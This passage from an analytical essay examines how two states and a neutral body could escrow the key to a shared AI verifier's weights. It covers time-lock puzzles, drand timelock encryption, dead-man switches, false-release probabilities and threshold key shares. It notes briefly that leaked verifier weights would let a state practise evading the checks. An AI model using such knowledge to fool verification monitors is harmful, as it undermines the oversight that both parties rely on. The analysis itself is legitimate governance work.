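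The special chips were about 21 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so a state that had them could solve a puzzle meant to take 30 days in about a day and a half. Rivest and colleagues expected a smaller difference because they thought consumer computers were nearly as fast as those of intelligence agencies, but they recommended trusted agents wherever the exact time of release mattered.

The delay also starts only when somebody begins computing. If nobody starts work on a ten-year puzzle for five years, the answer arrives about fifteen years after the puzzle was made. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might work best for puzzles that take less than a month to solve.

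For a verifier, the main drawback of a time-lock puzzle is that it can't respond to events. Gwern's *Time-lock encryption* remarks that it is hard to imagine abstract mathematics observing an assassination, and it is just as hard to imagine it observing a locked gate. If State B receives the puzzle in advance, it can start solving it at once and get the key even if State A cooperates throughout. A trustee could hold the puzzle until State A denies access, but could just as well hold the key instead.

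### Timelock encryption with drand

Rivest and colleagues also proposed a version in which trusted agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals. A user can lock a key so that it can be recovered only when enough agents have published their secrets for a chosen date. Some agents can disappear without blocking the release, and a few dishonest ones can't trigger it early.

The tlock system puts a similar idea into practice using drand, software that lets a group of servers jointly produce public random numbers. The group is called the League of Entropy. When Gailly and colleagues described it, companies, universities and foundations on several continents ran its 23 servers. The servers sign the number of the current round at regular intervals. Each holds a share of the signing key, and any 13 can together produce the signature.

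To lock a file until a certain date, a user encrypts it with the group's public key and the number of the round due at that time. The signature on that round is the decryption key. The servers need no information about the file. After they publish the signature, anyone with the encrypted file can open it, and even the person who locked it can't stop them.

With a threshold of 13 out of 23 servers, 12 conspiring servers cannot expose the secret early, and the release still works if 10 refuse. drand's *Timelock Encryption* warns that enough malicious servers could work out future signatures, and that a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption. One of drand's later networks started with 22 servers run by only 18 organisations, so the parties should count organisations rather than servers when they estimate how many would have to conspire.

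Independent operators may still run the same faulty code. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw with a very high potential impact in drand's software, which all the operators were supposed to trust. The flaw was there from June 2024, but nobody reported it until a member of the League did in February 2025. The developers issued a new version the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on a major network, because an attack would have been obvious.

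The network can also shut down before a file is due to open. In 2023 its developers found that a new network, fastnet, departed slightly from a technical standard. The League's members voted to replace it and delete their shares of its signing key. Romailler warned in *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet* that files locked until after the shutdown could never be opened. The developers had no list of users to contact, because anyone can lock a file without contacting the network. Fastnet was first due to close by the end of 2023. A later notice from drand gave users until 31 October 2024 to leave, but a file locked until 2030 would still be impossible to open.

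Gailly and colleagues suggest that such a network could sign a statement that a condition has been met, instead of a round number. The condition might be that State B has had no finding for 30 days. The operators can read the time from a clock, but they would have to judge whether State A had caused a denial. They would then be escrow agents, under the same pressure.

### False release and failed release

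A dead-man release can go wrong in two ways. In a false release, the secret gets out even though nobody has been denied access, for instance because the line carrying the signal broke. In a failed release, a party has been denied access but the secret stays locked.

Suppose the site sends a signal every day, each signal has a 1% chance of going missing, and three misses in a row trigger the release. If the misses are independent, the chance that any particular three days are all missed is 0.01³, or one in a million. There are about 365 places in a year where such a run could start:

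chance of false release in a year ≈ 365 × 0.01³ = 0.04%

With two misses it would be about 3.5%, and with four about 0.0004%.

These figures depend almost entirely on the misses being independent. At a 1% miss rate, the parties should expect to miss between three and four signals a year. If those misses usually fell in a single outage, a three-day trigger would release the secret in most years. After an outage on its test network, drand (2024) explained that failures in such systems often result from several bugs in succession. The people who could repair the line may also be away for the same holiday or cut off by the same storm.

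Even a rare long outage adds more risk of false release than all the scattered misses combined. If the line fails for at least three days once in 20 years, the yearly chance of false release is about 5%, more than a hundred times the first estimate. That is well above the example's 2% for theft, and if the release gives State B the weights, the harm is just as permanent.

A longer grace period, the time between the first missed signal and the release, makes an outage less likely to trigger a false release. If a 30-day outage happens once in 200 years, waiting 30 days instead of three would cut the yearly chance of false release from 5% to 0.5%. But it would also add 27 days to every genuine denial that lasts that long. With a 10% yearly chance of denial, the parties would lose up to 2.7 more days of access a year on average.

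Accidents that deny everyone access are harder to classify. A jammed safe delayed the internet's root key ceremony by about 75 hours. A three-day trigger would have released the secret roughly three hours before the ceremony began. The staff really couldn't get into the safe, so the release would not strictly have been false, but it would have gained almost nothing.

A fault in the release process can go unnoticed until one side actually denies access. For a release to work, somebody has to notice the missing signal, the trustee has to be free to act, the stored secret has to be correct, and a site has to have machines ready to use it. If each step has an independent 95% chance of working, the release fails almost one time in five (1 − 0.95⁴). A drill with a dummy secret would test most of these steps, but it could not show whether the trustee would defy a government.

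### Causing the silence

A party that wants the weights has a reason to stop the signal. If State B would receive the weights after three days without a signal, it could cut a cable and blame State A. With a 30-day grace period, State B would have to keep the site offline for longer without getting caught. A state that plans to cheat and wants to practise against the verifier might still find that worthwhile.

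People raised the same objection in 2013 about Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency. The journalist Glenn Greenwald said Snowden had arranged for others to get the full archive if anything happened to him, and described this as protection against American violence. But Snowden had several adversaries, and they wanted different things. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that in Snowden's position he would worry more about someone killing him to get the documents released than to keep them secret.

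The threat might still discourage State A from blocking a finding. Let G be what State A gains by blocking it, C what it loses if State B gets the secret, and p the probability it assigns to the release. Blocking is worthwhile for State A only if G is greater than p × C. If State A would lose five times as much from a release as it gains by blocking, the threat deters it only if it believes the chance of release is at least 20%.

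State A may have good reasons to doubt that the trustee would release the weights. A release can't undo a denial that has already happened, and the trustee may decide that spreading the weights would only make things worse. An automatic system removes that choice, but it also removes the chance for someone to notice that the cause was a technical fault, such as a broken cable.

The threat of release is also more believable if State A can inspect the arrangement. StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, argues that an adversary can verify a program with public code but not a lawyer's private instructions, although the adversary can't safely ignore the possibility that such instructions exist. Two states sharing a verifier would therefore do better to publish the rules and let both sides inspect the equipment, though this would also show an attacker which signals to cut.

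### An insurance file, sealed letters and Perimeter

In July 2010 WikiLeaks posted a large encrypted file named "insurance" beside its documents on the war in Afghanistan. This file is separate from the file of diplomatic cables that leaked with its passphrase. That December, Julian Assange said key parts of WikiLeaks' material would be released automatically if something happened to the organisation. British police arrested him a few days later, and he later spent five years in prison, but no passphrase for the insurance file is publicly known. Outsiders can't tell whether the conditions were never met, the people with the passphrase held back, or the threat was a bluff.

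WikiLeaks existed to publish secrets, so a release would have served its purpose while hurting its opponents. But releasing the verifier's weights could hurt both states, because either state could use them to practise evading the checks the other relied on. State A would therefore have more reason to doubt that anyone would release them.

Britain's letters of last resort rely on people rather than software. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Before opening one, a commander would reportedly make several checks, including whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting.

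The checks are a useful precedent, since one failed radio transmitter would not justify opening the safe. A verifier's trustee could be required to telephone both governments and visit the site before releasing anything. But the submarine commander already has the missiles and works for the state that wrote the letter, whereas a trustee who releases weights would be giving a state something it is not supposed to have. It would also be much easier for State B to fake a fault at one data centre than for an enemy to fake the destruction of Britain.

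The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, could order a nuclear strike after the leadership was killed. Former Soviet officers have described it as only partly automatic. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, the decision passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

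Parties to a verifier could copy the first step by arming the release only after somebody files a challenge, so that an outage in a month without challenges would release nothing. State B could still file a challenge as an excuse to arm it. Perimeter is a poor model for deterrence because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat can't deter a side that doesn't know about it. It may instead have helped by making Soviet leaders feel less pressure to launch before they were sure they were under attack. A dependable release could similarly make State B less likely to abandon the agreement after the first missed deadline.

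### Releasing a fourth share

A safer arrangement releases one share of the key. Suppose the key is split into four shares, any three of which can rebuild it. State A, State B and the neutral body hold one share each, and a trustee holds the fourth. Encrypted copies and approved machines are ready at sites that neither state can close. In normal times, all three parties must cooperate to load the verifier. If one of them denies the others use of the verifier for 30 days, the trustee releases the fourth share to all three, and any two of them can then rebuild the key.

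The next table uses the example's invented 10% yearly chance that each party is unavailable. Like the earlier calculations, it assumes that an unavailable party is gone for a full year. It also assumes, for now, that the trustee never fails.

| Arrangement | Expected days without access per year | Custodians who must conspire to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One usable copy | 36.5 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 key | 10.2 | 2 |
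| 3-of-3 key | 98.9 | 3 |
| 3-of-4 key, fourth share released after 30 days | 17.5 | 3 before a release, 2 after it |

The last figure has two parts. Exactly one party is unavailable in 24.3% of years, and the parties lose 30 days each time, an average of 7.3 days a year. At least two are unavailable in 2.8% of years. The fourth share doesn't help in those years, so the parties lose the whole year, which adds 10.2 days to the average.

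The parties lose about one more week of access a year than with a 2-of-3 key, but State A and a friendly custodian can't secretly read the weights whenever they like. They would need a third share, or a denial long enough to trigger the release, which State B would notice. The weights would also be harder for outsiders to steal. If each share has a 2% yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing three of four is about 0.003%, compared with 0.12% for losing two of three.

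A false release does much less damage here because it gives nobody the weights. If each party guards its share as before, the yearly risk of theft rises only to 0.12%, the same as for an ordinary 2-of-3 key. The parties can then destroy all the old shares, generate new ones, and lock the new fourth share away. State B also has little reason to fake a denial, because it would still have to persuade the neutral body to join it.

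*Paralysis Proofs*, by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, addresses a similar problem for people who jointly own digital money. If three owners all have to sign, one lost key freezes the money for good. The paper's system starts with three required signatures and drops to two when there is evidence that one owner has disappeared. The other owners post a challenge on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can censor. The challenged owner can cancel the removal by replying within a fixed time.

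This procedure would make it harder for State B and the neutral body to cut State A's communications and then declare it absent. But it tests only whether an owner can still respond, so State A could answer every challenge within minutes and still withhold its share. The same paper has a separate design for companies that hold customers' money, which also covers a refusal to provide service. A verifier would need a similar test, one that lets State A stop the 30-day clock only by supplying its share.

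Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a rule like this can take a right away from someone who has done nothing wrong. In one of their examples, any three of four people can open an account, and one of them disappears. If any two of the remaining three are then allowed to open it, each of the three loses the power to block the other two. The fourth share creates the same problem. If State A causes the denial, the release lets State B and the neutral body go ahead without State A, but it also lets State A and the neutral body go ahead without State B.

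The parties can prevent this by splitting the key separately for each possible absence. If State A refused, rebuilding the key would take one piece each from State B, the neutral body and the trustee. Two other splits would cover a refusal by State B or by the neutral body. The trustee would release only the piece for the party that refused, so State A could not combine the released piece with its pieces from the other two splits. The trustee's three pieces also come from different splits, so together they reveal nothing about the key. If each state accuses the other of sabotage, though, the trustee has to decide which piece to release.

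If there is also a 10% chance that the trustee is unavailable, the expected time without access rises from 17.5 to about 26 days a year. The parties could reduce this to about 20 days by splitting the trustee's share among three trustees and letting any two release it. They would then have to find three more independent bodies besides the neutral one they already need.

Timelock encryption could replace the trustees. Each month the three parties would draw new shares, destroy the old ones and lock the new fourth share for a little over 30 days. If all three kept cooperating, each locked share would be out of date when it opened. If State A refused to take part in the next exchange, the latest fourth share would open on schedule, and the other two could use it. Gailly and colleagues describe a similar method for money, in which the owner moves the funds before the key to them is released.

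The method has a weakness that using a trustee would avoid. Two custodians who secretly kept their old shares could combine them with an old fourth share as soon as it opened. If custodians cheat this way, the key is only as secret as a 2-of-3 key from the second month onwards.

With either method, the release comes far too late for a finding due within 72 hours. Because a false release of one share does little harm, the parties could wait less than 30 days. A ten-day grace period would reduce the expected time without access from 17.5 to 12.7 days a year, again assuming a trustee who never fails. It would also release the share in a case like the order against Fable 5, which lasted eighteen days.
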